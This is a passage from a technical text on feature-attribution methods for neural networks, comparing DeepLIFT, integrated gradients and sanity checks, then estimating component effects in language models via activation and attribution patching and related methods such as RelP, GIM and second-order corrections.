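Sundararajan and colleagues constructed two small networks to show what this approximation can do:

$$A = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

$$B = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \text{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

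If $x_1$ is at least 1, $\text{ReLU}(x_1) - 1$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ are equal, so the outputs are equal too. If $x_1$ is below 1, both outer pre-activations are zero or negative, so both networks output 0. The two networks therefore agree on every input.

At $(3, 1)$ with a reference of $(0, 0)$, both outputs rise from 0 to 1, but the methods divide the rise as follows:

| | Network A | Network B |
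|---|---|---|
| Outer pre-activation, reference → actual | −1 → 1 | 0 → 1 |
| Chord slope of the outer ReLU | 1/2 | 1 |
| Chord slope of the inner ReLU for $x_1$ | 1 | 2/3 |
| Rescale | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) |
| Gradient × input | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |

Gradient × input gives the same scores for both networks, but the scores sum to 2. Rescale gives the right total for both networks but divides it differently.

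Following network B along the straight path shows where the difference comes from:

| Fraction of the path | Input | $\text{ReLU}(x_1 - 1)$ | $\text{ReLU}(x_2)$ | Outer pre-activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/3 | (1, 1/3) | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 |
| 1/2 | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (3, 1) | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The outer unit is off for the first half of the path, because $x_2$ pushes its pre-activation below zero before $x_1$ passes its threshold. Rescale uses only the endpoints, 0 and 1, and the chord between them has slope 1, as if the unit had been on throughout. It therefore also counts the changes during the first half, when the two inner units each rise by 0.5 and cancel each other. This adds 0.5 to the score of $x_1$ and subtracts 0.5 from that of $x_2$.

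In network A, both inner units respond linearly between the two runs. The outer pre-activation rises steadily from −1 to 1, so the outer unit is on for half the path, and the chord slope of 1/2 correctly reflects this.

This failure occurs only when both inputs change. If $x_2$ stays at 0, completeness gives $x_1$ the whole rise of 2 in either network. It also requires several signals to meet in the network, because chord slopes multiply exactly in a single chain of functions.

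In this example, Rescale matches integrated gradients if the path is split at $(1, 1/3)$ and the scores from the two stretches are added. From $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1/3)$, both inputs to network B score zero, because the output stays at 0 and the outer unit's chord slope is 0. From there to $(3, 1)$, the outer unit's chord slope is 3/4, and the contributions are $2 \cdot 3/4 = 1.5$ and $-2/3 \cdot 3/4 = -0.5$. With more and shorter stretches, the chord slopes approach the derivatives, and Rescale approaches integrated gradients in any network of this kind. A user can therefore split the path once and check whether the scores change, which takes one more forward pass and one more backward pass.

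### Is dependence on internal structure a fault?

Sundararajan and colleagues require that two networks with the same output for every input receive the same attributions, a property they call implementation invariance. They argue that a network often has more weights than it needs, so training can reach different weights that compute the same function, and the attributions should not depend on which ones it reaches. Integrated gradients has this property because its formula uses only the derivatives of the function the whole network computes.

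RevealCancel gives $(1.5, -0.5)$ for both A and B, but it lacks the property too. For $\text{ReLU}(\text{ReLU}(x_1) + \text{ReLU}(x_2) - 1)$ at $(2, 1)$ with a zero reference, RevealCancel assigns about 1.33 to $x_1$ and 0.67 to $x_2$. Replacing $\text{ReLU}(x_1)$ with $\text{ReLU}(2x_1) - \text{ReLU}(x_1)$ leaves the function unchanged, but the scores become 1.4 and 0.6. They change because the replacement introduces a negative term, and RevealCancel treats negative terms separately from positive ones. Rescale gives the same scores for both versions.

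Implementation invariance narrows the choice of method but leaves many options, because any increasing path from the reference to the input gives a complete and implementation-invariant method. In the example, switching $x_1$ before $x_2$ gives $(2, -1)$, and switching $x_2$ first gives $(1, 0)$. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight line because it is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. However, they acknowledge that averaging over all switching orders, as the Shapley value does, also has this property. Rescale's scores of $(2, -1)$ for network B are defensible because they match the result of switching $x_1$ first. The difficulty is that the network's wiring determines which order the scores match.

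Whether this matters depends on what the user wants to explain. A biologist who trains a network on DNA to learn about cells doesn't care how the network arranges its thresholds. If the method scores a motif differently in two networks that compute the same function, at least one of the scores misleads her.

An engineer who wants to know how a particular network works has more use for scores that depend on its structure. Networks A and B compute their output differently, since one hidden unit in B does not respond to $x_1$ until $x_1$ exceeds 1, while in A the threshold is in the outer unit. The hidden units' scores should reflect such differences. Rescale's scores are also unaffected by changes to the weights that make no real difference to the computation, such as reordering the hidden units, or doubling all the weights and the bias that enter a ReLU while halving the weights that leave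 it.

This defence works better for hidden units than for inputs. Rescale's scores for network B differ from those for network A because its outer slope counts the unit as on, although the unit was off for half the path. This misdescribes B's behaviour along the straight path and gives the engineer no extra information about B's mechanism.

An implementation-invariant method can also expose a flaw in a network's architecture if the flaw affects the function the network computes. Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts the activity of molecules and found that several atoms received identical scores even though they were bonded to different atoms. The architecture did not fully combine the features of atoms and atom pairs, so atoms of the same type with the same number of each kind of bond had to contribute identically.

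### Layer-wise integrated gradients

A compromise is to cut the network at chosen layers, apply integrated gradients within each piece and combine the results. With no cuts, this is ordinary integrated gradients. If each piece contains one nonlinear layer and the pieces are joined by the chain rule for multipliers, the result is Rescale, by the one-layer proof. In network B, a cut after the inner units makes their outputs follow a straight path from $(0, 0)$ to $(2, 1)$. The outer unit is on along that whole path, and the result is again $(2, -1)$. The choice of cuts therefore determines how much the scores depend on the network's internal structure.

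Suzuki, Hino and Murata (2026), in *LIG*, applied this idea to the language model BERT-base, which has twelve attention heads in each layer. They split every layer into its attention heads and the rest, which they call the MLP. They attributed the size of the change in each head's output to the tokens, and the size of the change in the layer's output to the heads. A token's total share is its share of the change in each head's output multiplied by that head's share of the change in the layer's output, summed over the heads.

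They compared these shares with integrated gradients across the whole layer, using 1,700 sentences and typically 32 integration steps. The measure was the distance between the two lists of shares, which is 0 for identical lists and about 1.41 if each list gives everything to a different token. The results depended strongly on the reference:

| Reference for the whole layer | Smallest distance found |
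|---|---|
| Zero vectors | 0.769 |
| The output token's own vector in every position | 0.214 |

Suzuki and colleagues warn against comparing distances across references, because the reference also changes the scale. The residual connection, which carries each token's vector past the attention heads unchanged, is probably another reason for the gap. The step from heads to output holds this connection fixed, so with zero vectors as the reference, the combined scores omit what a token contributes through it, while the whole-layer scores include it. This omission doesn't occur when the reference is the token's own vector, because the connection's value then doesn't change.

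Combining shares of a vector's length also loses information that multipliers keep. Suppose one token changes a head's output by $(3, 0)$ and another changes it by $(0, 4)$. The total change has length 5, which integrated gradients divides into 1.8 (36%) and 3.2 (64%). If the rest of the layer uses only the first coordinate, the first token has all the influence on the output, but the combined calculation still gives it 36%. Multipliers would avoid this because they treat each coordinate separately.

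The experiment measures whether two versions of integrated gradients agree, which doesn't show that either is right. Suzuki and colleagues tested only BERT-base and did not include DeepLIFT. They chose this small model because integrating at every head takes a lot of computation, which would be a larger obstacle for current language models.

### Removing features: Sensitivity-n

If the scores describe the network, they should predict what happens when someone removes features. Ancona and colleagues made this into a test. A method satisfies Sensitivity-n if, for every set $S$ of $n$ features, the scores in the set add up to the change in output when those features return to their reference values:

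$$\sum_{i \in S} \phi_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ with the features in } S \text{ at reference})$$

With $n$ equal to the total number of features, this is completeness. With $n = 1$, it describes occlusion, which satisfies it by construction.

No method can satisfy Sensitivity-$n$ for every $n$ on most networks. In the saturation example from the beginning, removing either input alone leaves the output at 1, so Sensitivity-1 requires both scores to be 0. Removing both inputs lowers the output by 1, so Sensitivity-2 requires the scores to add up to 1, which is impossible if both are 0.

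Ancona and colleagues' proof generalises this contradiction. They argue that any nonlinear model has two features for which removing both changes the output by a different amount than the sum of the changes from removing each alone. If each feature's score matches the change from removing it alone, the two scores cannot add up to the change from removing both, so a method must fail for either $n = 1$ or $n = 2$. They conclude that the methods they study pass for every $n$ only if the model behaves linearly.

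Scores can predict the effect of every removal only if the effects of removing individual features add up. This holds for linear models and for few others of practical interest. One nonlinear example is $x_1^2 + x_2^2$, whose features do not interact, so Rescale, integrated gradients and occlusion all predict every removal exactly. When the condition does not hold, the errors may appear only when larger sets are removed. With three inputs of 1 and a reference of 0, the maximum stays at 1 until all three inputs are removed, so scores of zero are correct for removing any one or two inputs but wrong for removing all three.

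Since perfect scores are impossible, Ancona and colleagues measured how close each method came to them. For each input, they drew 100 random sets of features at each set size, up to about 80% of the features, and correlated the sets' summed scores with the changes in output. They then averaged the results over about 1,000 inputs from each dataset. The networks included small digit classifiers with four kinds of nonlinear unit, two larger image networks and two classifiers of film reviews.

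Rescale and integrated gradients behaved very similarly on nearly all the networks tested. The exception was a recurrent network (an LSTM), where the tested version of DeepLIFT counted products twice. On the simpler film-review network, which was nearly linear, every method predicted the effects of removing features almost perfectly. On Inception V3, the largest image network, all the gradient-based methods often got the sign of a feature's effect wrong.

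Occlusion did best for small sets and got steadily worse as the sets grew. Similarly, in a separate test on a handwritten zero, removing the pixels that occlusion ranked highest had the larger effect at first, but after about 20 removals the pixels chosen by integrated gradients had the larger effect. A ranking that is better for finding the single most important feature can therefore be worse for finding an important group.

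These results cover networks from 2017 and earlier, none of them transformers. The test used correlation, which ignores scale, so scores that were all twice the correct size would still correlate perfectly. It also "removed" a pixel by setting it to 0, although the digit images ran from −1 for the background to 1 for the strokes. Removing a background pixel therefore turned it grey, and the test measured how well the scores matched the effect of that change.

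### Randomising the weights

Scores that describe what a network has learned should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced trained weights with random ones, working from the output down to the input, and compared the attribution maps before and after each step. In another test, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

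The plain gradient changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative signals, hardly changed when the weights were randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained network.

In the maps from integrated gradients and gradient × input, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of the network were randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the ranking by signed score became unrelated to the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

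Adebayo and colleagues traced the surviving outline to the multiplication by the input. This effect can be strong. Suppose four fifths of the pixels equal the reference, as in a typical image of a handwritten digit, and therefore score zero in both maps. Even if the other scores are unrelated random numbers, the rank correlation of the absolute scores is about 0.98, because both maps rank the background last. With signs included, the random scores fall equally on either side of zero, and the correlation is about zero.

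DeepLIFT multiplies by the input's difference from the reference in the same way. Adebayo and colleagues discussed DeepLIFT but did not test it. The calculation still applies, so a recognisable digit in a DeepLIFT map is not evidence that the network has learned anything.

### Why DeepLIFT passes where similar methods fail

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested DeepLIFT alongside a wide range of methods that change the rules of backpropagation, including several forms of LRP. They used 200 images for each of three networks, two of them the large image classifiers VGG-16 and ResNet-50. In most of these methods, randomising the later layers left the map almost unchanged, although those layers decide the predicted class. One version of LRP produced practically the same map for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on a picture containing both animals. DeepLIFT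 was the only method in the group to pass. (The researchers classed LRP's basic rule as a gradient method, since it equals gradient × input in these networks.)

The failing LRP versions pass back only positive relevance, or mostly positive relevance. Each layer then multiplies the relevance by a matrix without negative entries, and a long product of such matrices tends to turn every starting vector in the same direction. A small matrix shows the effect:

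$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let the perpendicular vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ stand for two different classes at the output. Multiplying them by the matrix with rows $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ gives $(2, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$, which raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 0.8. After two multiplications it is 0.976, and after three 0.997. Since a saliency map usually shows only relative sizes, the two classes end up with nearly the same map. Matrices with negative entries don't always make the vectors more similar. With rows $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$, for example, the two vectors stay perpendicular after any number of multiplications.

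Sixt and colleagues measured this by replacing the relevance near the output with random vectors, passing these back through the network and comparing their directions. The vectors reached a similarity of at least 0.99 in all the methods except DeepLIFT and LRP's basic rule, although they converged less on VGG-16 under one LRP setting that gives heavy weight to negative relevance.

DeepLIFT avoids this because its linear rule lets a contribution change sign when it passes through a negative weight. When Sixt and colleagues removed these sign changes, DeepLIFT converged as quickly as the worst methods. This ablation is good evidence for their explanation. It concerns the linear layers, whose rule is the same under Rescale and RevealCancel.

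### Later tests and what passing means

Later studies mostly agree that DeepLIFT responds to the weights, but they measured responses of different sizes. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that maps from both DeepLIFT and DeepSHAP changed after randomisation. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that the average similarity between DeepLIFT's maps for VGG-16 before and after randomisation ranged from 0.27 to 0.72 across three measures, so DeepLIFT could pass or fail a strict threshold depending on the measure.

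Several 2026 papers show how a single measure can mislead. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the patch rankings in a model's built-in attribution map and its randomised version were negatively correlated, and their top tenths overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. Their cosine similarity was still 0.963, which on its own would look like a clear failure. Cosine similarity is high here because two smooth maps without negative values point in roughly the same direction. For example, scores of $(10, 11)$ and $(11, 10)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.995, although their order is reversed. Integrated gradients, which has signed scores, had a cosine similarity of 0.628 in the same test.

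*Playing the Network Backward* compares the order of absolute scores before and after all layers are randomized. On VGG-16, ε-LRP preserved the order most, with a correlation of 0.341. Some of that preservation probably comes from multiplying by the input, since ε-LRP is nearly gradient × input in a ReLU network. On ResNet-50, integrated gradients was among the methods that preserved the order most.

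Comparing two random networks helps to interpret such numbers. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), a tool for explaining weather models, compares the maps of five random versions of a network with each other and with the trained network's map. If the trained network's map and a random network's map have a correlation of 0.3, and the maps of two random networks do too, the shared input and architecture are enough to explain the similarity. The tool also avoids Spearman's rank correlation, because the many near-zero scores in its maps would raise the correlation without meaning anything.

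The test's result also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained both a digit and a shape, and trained one network to recognise the digit and another to recognise the shape. The correct answer was largely known, since each network should use only one of the two objects. Guided backpropagation, which had failed the original test, highlighted the right object and gave clearly different maps for a random network. The paper concluded that its check gave no reason to prefer the plain gradient to guided backpropagation.

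Passing the randomisation test is weak evidence for a method. The plain gradient passes, yet it gives zero to both inputs in the saturation example. A map can also change just because the random network hardly responds to its input. This may be why attributions for the weather model Aurora faded almost to nothing in *GeoXplain* (2026) once all the model's layers were random. *GeoXplain* treats both this test and completeness as necessary but insufficient for trusting a map, and Sarpong and Commey take the same view of randomisation.

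### An order of checks

The cheapest checks come first, because a failure there makes the later results meaningless.

1. Compute the completeness residual separately for each reference, and correct any missing rule before going on.
2. Explain a second, unrelated class for the same input. If the two maps are nearly the same, the scores do not explain the choice of class.
3. Split the path from reference to input once, apply the method to both halves and add the scores. If they change noticeably, compute integrated gradients with the same reference for a sample of inputs. Some disagreement is normal between methods: Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation was below 0.5. A difference shows that the path matters, but not that integrated gradients is right, since its intermediate inputs may be unlike anything in the training data.
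4. Return the highest-scoring features to their reference values and measure the change in output. Do the same with equally many random features that also differ from the reference. Test important features in groups as well as singly, because redundant features can hide each other's effect.
5. Randomise the weights from the output downwards, with several random seeds. Compare signed scores, leave out features that equal the reference, and include comparisons between random networks.
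6. If the scores will support a scientific claim, train the same architecture on artificial data in which the relevant features are known, and check whether the method finds them.

For scores of hidden units, the fourth check becomes a replacement of internal activations, known as activation patching.

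## Estimating the effect of components inside language models

To learn how a language model produces an answer, researchers first have to find which of its hundreds or thousands of internal components matter. Activation patching tests them one at a time by overwriting a component's value during a run and measuring how the output changes. This takes a separate run for each component, so researchers often estimate the results from a single gradient. The estimate is a contribution score that uses tangent slopes as multipliers, and it fails in the same cases as gradient × input.

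### Activation patching

Many studies use the indirect object identification (IOI) task. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". A second prompt swaps the names, so the right answer is "John". The output to explain is a single number $M$, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

The researcher runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations. She then runs the first prompt again, but replaces the output of one component, such as an attention head, with its value from the second prompt. If the two stored values are $a$ and $a' = a + \delta$, the component's effect is

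$$\Delta = M(a + \delta) - M(a)$$

Replacing a head's output with its output on the second prompt lowers $M$ sharply if the head carries the name's identity, and has no effect if the head's output is the same on both prompts. This is occlusion applied to internal components, with the second prompt as the reference. As with occlusion, the separate effects need not add up to the total difference between the two outputs.

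The number of runs grows with the number of components. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which is manageable. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads and 458,752 neurons in its feedforward layers (the layers between the attention layers, also called MLPs). Testing each token position separately multiplies the number of runs by the number of positions.

### Attribution patching

Neel Nanda proposed attribution patching as a cheaper alternative. It estimates the effect from the derivative of $M$ on the first prompt:

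$$\hat\Delta = \sum_k \frac{\partial M}{\partial a_k}\,(a'_k - a_k)$$

The sum runs over the numbers in the component's activation vector. One forward pass on each prompt gives the differences, and one backward pass gives the derivatives for every component in the model.

Each term is a difference multiplied by a slope, as in DeepLIFT, with the second prompt as the reference. The sign is reversed because patching measures the change from the first prompt to the second. But the slope is the tangent at the first prompt, so the estimate is accurate only if $M$ changes almost linearly with the patch.

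A gradient-based estimate can be far off for an attention head that chooses between two tokens, because the head's softmax saturates like a sigmoid. Suppose the gap between the two scores is 6 on the first prompt and 0 on the second. The attention weight on the first token falls from 0.998 to 0.5, a drop of 0.498. At a gap of 6 the sigmoid is almost flat, with a slope of about 0.0025, so the tangent gives an estimated drop of only 0.015. Multiplying the change in the gap by the chord slope, $0.498/6 = 0.083$, gives the exact drop.

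| Change in the gap | True change in the weight | Tangent slope at the start | Chord slope between the two prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 → 0 | −0.498 | −0.015 | −0.498 |
| 0 → 6 | 0.498 | 1.5 | 0.498 |
| 6 → 4 | −0.016 | −0.005 | −0.166 |

The second row swaps the roles of the prompts. The tangent now predicts a rise of 1.5, which is impossible because the weight cannot exceed 1. Changing which prompt we differentiate on can therefore turn a large underestimate into a large overestimate.

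In the last row, the patched component accounts for only part of the change and lowers the gap from 6 to 4. The chord between the two prompts is too steep by a factor of ten because it spans a change in every component, whereas activation patching changes only one. DeepLIFT's contributions therefore correctly divide up the total change from one prompt to the other, but they do not necessarily predict the result of any single patch. The right chord for a single patch would end at the patched run, but attribution patching is meant to avoid computing that run.

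### RelP: relevance rules in place of the gradient

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues replaced the gradient in attribution patching with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation. Their method, RelP, multiplies these coefficients by the same activation differences and needs the same three passes.

The coefficients come from the LRP rules described earlier. These rules hold the standard deviation fixed in normalisation, use the slope $f(z)/z$ for activation functions and apply the half split in models that have gates. The researchers list a rule for holding attention weights fixed as an option but did not use it in their experiments, so RelP treats the softmax as attribution patching does.

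Attribution patching and RelP were both compared with true activation patching on 100 pairs of IOI prompts in eight models. The correlations for five of the models are below, with attribution patching first and RelP second. The residual stream is the running sum of what earlier components have added to a token's vector.

| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feedforward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
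| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |

RelP did better than attribution patching in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and component type. The gains were largest for feedforward outputs, where attribution patching was sometimes useless. On Qwen2-7B, the largest model, RelP's correlations were only 0.55 to 0.62, so its accuracy on small models may not carry over to larger ones. Correlation also doesn't measure whether the estimated effects are the right size.

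In a second experiment, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues searched Pythia-70M for the features that make a verb agree with its subject. The features came from sparse autoencoders, networks that express a model's activations as combinations of a few, often interpretable features. RelP found sets of features that preserved the model's behaviour about as well as those found by integrated gradients, which needed ten steps.

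### GIM: a different temperature for the softmax

GIM, a method published by Edin and colleagues in 2026, uses a higher softmax temperature in the backward pass, dividing the scores by a number greater than 1, and leaves the forward pass unchanged. In the two-token example, a temperature of 2 gives the slope of $\sigma(z/2)$, which is 0.023 at a gap of 6. The predicted drop rises from 0.015 to 0.136, still far below the actual drop of 0.498.

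The method addresses redundancy between tokens. If two tokens carry the same information and a head attends less to one, the softmax shifts weight to the other and the output hardly changes. The gradient therefore gives both tokens low scores, as it does for the two redundant inputs in the saturation example.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, compared GIM with true activation patching. On Pythia-410M, GIM reduced the error for attention heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. But for the five heads with the largest true effects, GIM was significantly worse than attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task, measured by average error as a percentage of the range of true effects. For GPT-2 Small on IOI, this error rose from 18% to 55%. The change in temperature may therefore improve estimates for the many heads that matter little while distorting estimates for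 the few that matter most.

Zhang and Wang point out that GIM was built to find faithful circuits (sets of connections that together reproduce a behaviour), not to estimate the effect of single components. These aims can conflict because patching one component makes the softmax shift weight to the redundant token, and activation patching includes this compensation in the effect it measures. A method that removes the compensation should therefore disagree with single patches, although it may be better at finding components that matter as a group.

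### A second-order correction

Zhang and Wang's own repair adds the next term of the Taylor series:

$$\hat\Delta_2 = \nabla M \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H\,\delta$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of $M$ with respect to the component's activation. It would be too large to compute, but the formula only needs its product with $\delta$. Differentiating $\nabla M \cdot \delta$ gives this product and takes one additional backward pass. Wall-clock time is about 2.8 times that of attribution patching.

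In the two-token softmax, the extra term raises the predicted drop by 0.044, to 0.059. One correction is not enough when the step is this long, so Zhang and Wang also divide the patch into $K$ equal steps and apply the correction at the start of each. With five steps, the predicted drop is 0.488, within 2% of the true drop.

The ratio of the correction to the original estimate can also help identify inaccurate estimates. This ratio is about 3 in the softmax example, and Zhang and Wang flag estimates where it exceeds 0.3. On Pythia-410M, that threshold caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36% of the flagged estimates were that far off.

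They tested the correction on models with up to 9 billion parameters. The tasks were IOI, recalling facts, and Greater-Than, in which the model completes a date range with a later year. These are the errors for the five most important heads, in percent:

| Model and task | Attribution patching | One correction | Five steps | Integrated gradients, ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
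| GPT-2 Small, Greater-Than | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | not run |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | not run |

Using five steps worked well on indirect object identification (IOI) in most models but helped little on facts. On Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot and more than doubled the error. Across nine combinations, the five-step version matched integrated gradients on seven and outperformed it on two, with the same number of backward passes.

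Integrated gradients along the path of a single patch must converge to the exact effect as the steps get shorter, but on Pythia-410M the method's error was 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35. This suggests that the estimates and the true measurements differ for some reason other than step size, so curvature may not explain all of the large errors on facts.

The amount of compute the correction needs is also less clear than the headline figures suggest. Zhang and Wang count ten backward passes per head for both the five-step correction and ten-step integrated gradients. Yet they ran the correction on Llama-3.1-8B and ruled out integrated gradients because it would take about 25 GPU-days per task. They explain that the correction can handle all heads in the same backward passes. But a joint calculation adds terms for pairs of heads that change together, and these terms are not part of the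 effect of a single patch. Take $M = a_1 a_2$, with both factors going from 1 to 2. Patching either factor alone raises $M$ by exactly 1, as the gradient predicts, but the joint correction adds another 0.5 to each estimate. Correcting all heads at once therefore saves compute but includes these extra terms, and a correct calculation needs separate passes for each head.

Attribution patching can underestimate important components. In GPT-2 Small, head 11 in layer 4, which detects repeated names, has the seventh-largest true effect on IOI, 0.765, but attribution patching estimates 0.174 and ranks it 27th. A single correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. Researchers commonly use attribution patching to shortlist components, then run activation patching on those. The second step catches inflated scores, but a head underestimated this much would not make the shortlist.

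### Where the error arises

Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, and that corrections at the patched unit therefore cannot work. They measured the curvature of $M$ with respect to a neuron's pre-activation $z$ and compared it with $f''(z)$, the curvature of the neuron's own activation function. The curvature of $M$ was 2 to 66 times larger, and the two hardly correlated ($r = 0.04$). Correcting the estimates with $f''(z)$ produced errors above 750%.

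Their conclusion must hold for attention heads because the patch replaces a head's output, after the softmax. Any nonlinear operation that can cause an error is therefore downstream of the patch.

The argument is weaker for neurons. If the neuron outputs $h = f(z)$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{d^2M}{dz^2} = \frac{d^2M}{dh^2}\,f'(z)^2 + \frac{dM}{dh}\,f''(z)$$

The neuron's own curvature contributes to the error in proportion to $dM/dh$, the effect of the neuron's output on $M$. The comparison that Zhang and Wang describe omits this factor. Because the factor varies widely between neurons, $f''(z)$ alone could correlate poorly with the total error even if everything downstream were linear and the neuron caused all of the error.

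Their own measurements provide a better test. Setting a neuron's pre-activation to its value on the second prompt also sets its output to the value on the second prompt. Patching the pre-activation and patching the output are therefore the same intervention, with the same true effect and the same downstream response. The estimates differ only in whether the gradient has to pass through the neuron's activation function. Zhang and Wang report these median errors:

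| Model | Pre-activation, attribution patching | Pre-activation, one correction | Output, attribution patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% | 4.3% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 15.6% | 6.2% |

Moving the estimate past a single activation function removes more than 80% of the error. So for these neurons, most of the error arises at the patched unit, contrary to the general claim.

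The improvement takes no extra computation, because the two forward passes already provide both outputs. Multiplying their difference by the gradient at the neuron's output is the same as using the chord slope for the activation function. This method was more accurate here than the second-order correction.

RelP supports local rules in a different way. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues patched the output of a whole feedforward layer, so every remaining nonlinear operation was downstream. Changing the slopes of those operations raised the correlation in GPT-2 Large from 0.01 to 0.96. Applying this kind of rule at every later operation can repair errors there that a rule at the patched unit cannot.

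### Models without layer normalisation

Layer normalisation seemed a likely source of the downstream error, because it lets every component affect the scale of all the others. Holding the standard deviation fixed had also helped most in experiments by Ali and colleagues.

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this by removing normalisation from GPT-2. They replaced the standard deviation with a constant in one layer at a time and trained the model a little further after each replacement. The resulting models predicted text almost as well as the originals.

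Baroni and colleagues compared attribution patching with activation patching on 480 IOI prompts, patching the residual stream before each layer. Removing normalisation did not make attribution patching more accurate. On average, the error was slightly larger than in a model given the same extra training but with its normalisation kept, though the difference (0.026) was small compared with the variation between layers (0.082). They concluded that the errors probably come from other nonlinear operations.

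In GPT-2, RelP differs from attribution patching only in how it treats normalisation and activation functions. If normalisation isn't the main problem, RelP's gains in GPT-2 probably come mostly from how it treats activation functions, which fits the results for single neurons. This inference is tentative because other operations in the retrained model may do some of what normalisation did, and because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues did not report results for each rule separately.

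### Learning a ranking by gradient descent

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains a ranking of components directly rather than estimating individual effects. Every component starts with a score of 0. Each training step picks a pair of prompts and a random number $k$, then turns the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$. A component with weight $\alpha$ outputs $\alpha$ times its normal value plus $1 - \alpha$ times its value on the second prompt. Gradient descent then adjusts the scores so that the model keeps giving the answer to the first prompt.

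Because $k$ varies, one ranking has to work for selections of every size, with each smaller selection contained in the larger ones. After a single step of plain gradient descent, the method's scores are on average a form of integrated gradients with a constant subtracted. Further training lets the ranking take account of how components work together.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) tests such rankings by keeping the top-ranked components or connections, from 0.1% to all of them, and giving the rest their values from the second prompt. Faithfulness is the share of the original logit difference that remains, and the main score is the area under the faithfulness curve. On the official leaderboard, which covers 12 combinations of task and model, Matryoshka attribution came first with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. It also beat integrated gradients,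 GIM and AttnLRP in the researchers' own tests.

A circuit that reproduced the full model exactly at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means that the selected components favour the right answer, on average, more than five times as strongly as the full model does, so the selection must leave out components that work against that answer. The ranking is therefore good at finding components that promote an answer, but it doesn't describe how promoting and opposing components balance in the full model.

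Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the score has no upper limit and gives large circuits too much weight. They propose a second measure that counts only whether the right answer ranks above the wrong one and that gives small circuits more weight. They report that their method does well on this measure too.

MIB also measures how far a circuit's faithfulness departs from 1, and this measure can rank methods differently from the main one. In Zhang and Wang's tests of Gemma-2-2B on IOI, a version of integrated gradients scored 3.29 on the main measure, while attribution patching scored only 1.28. But attribution patching stayed closer to the full model, with a deviation of 0.045 compared with 0.054 for the integrated gradients method.

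### Doing without a second prompt

The method in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) uses only one prompt. It starts with the vector that converts the model's final state into the logit of the target token, and passes this vector backwards through a linear approximation of the model. A component's score is the dot product of its output with the vector that reaches it. The approximation uses the slope $f(z)/z$ for activation functions and AttnLRP's approximation for the softmax. Within an attention head, the method sends half of the credit through the values and a quarter each through the queries and keys.

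One experiment ranked the heads and neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, removed or restored them in order, and measured the probability of the correct token. Scores are higher when removing or restoring a few components is enough to destroy or recover the prediction. On factual sentences, the method scored 123.5 and attribution patching scored 81.4. On indirect object identification (IOI), they scored 86.9 and 84.4, but ranking attention heads by the size of their activations scored 92.9.

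The method also agreed reasonably well with true activation patching on IOI. Across all 1,024 heads, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 heads were the same. Because the method explains the logit of a single token, it misses heads that work by suppressing competing tokens. Jantsch and colleagues suggest that a different target could fix this.

Each method leads on a different test, and no study compares all of them:

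| Test | Leading method | Computation |
|---|---|---|
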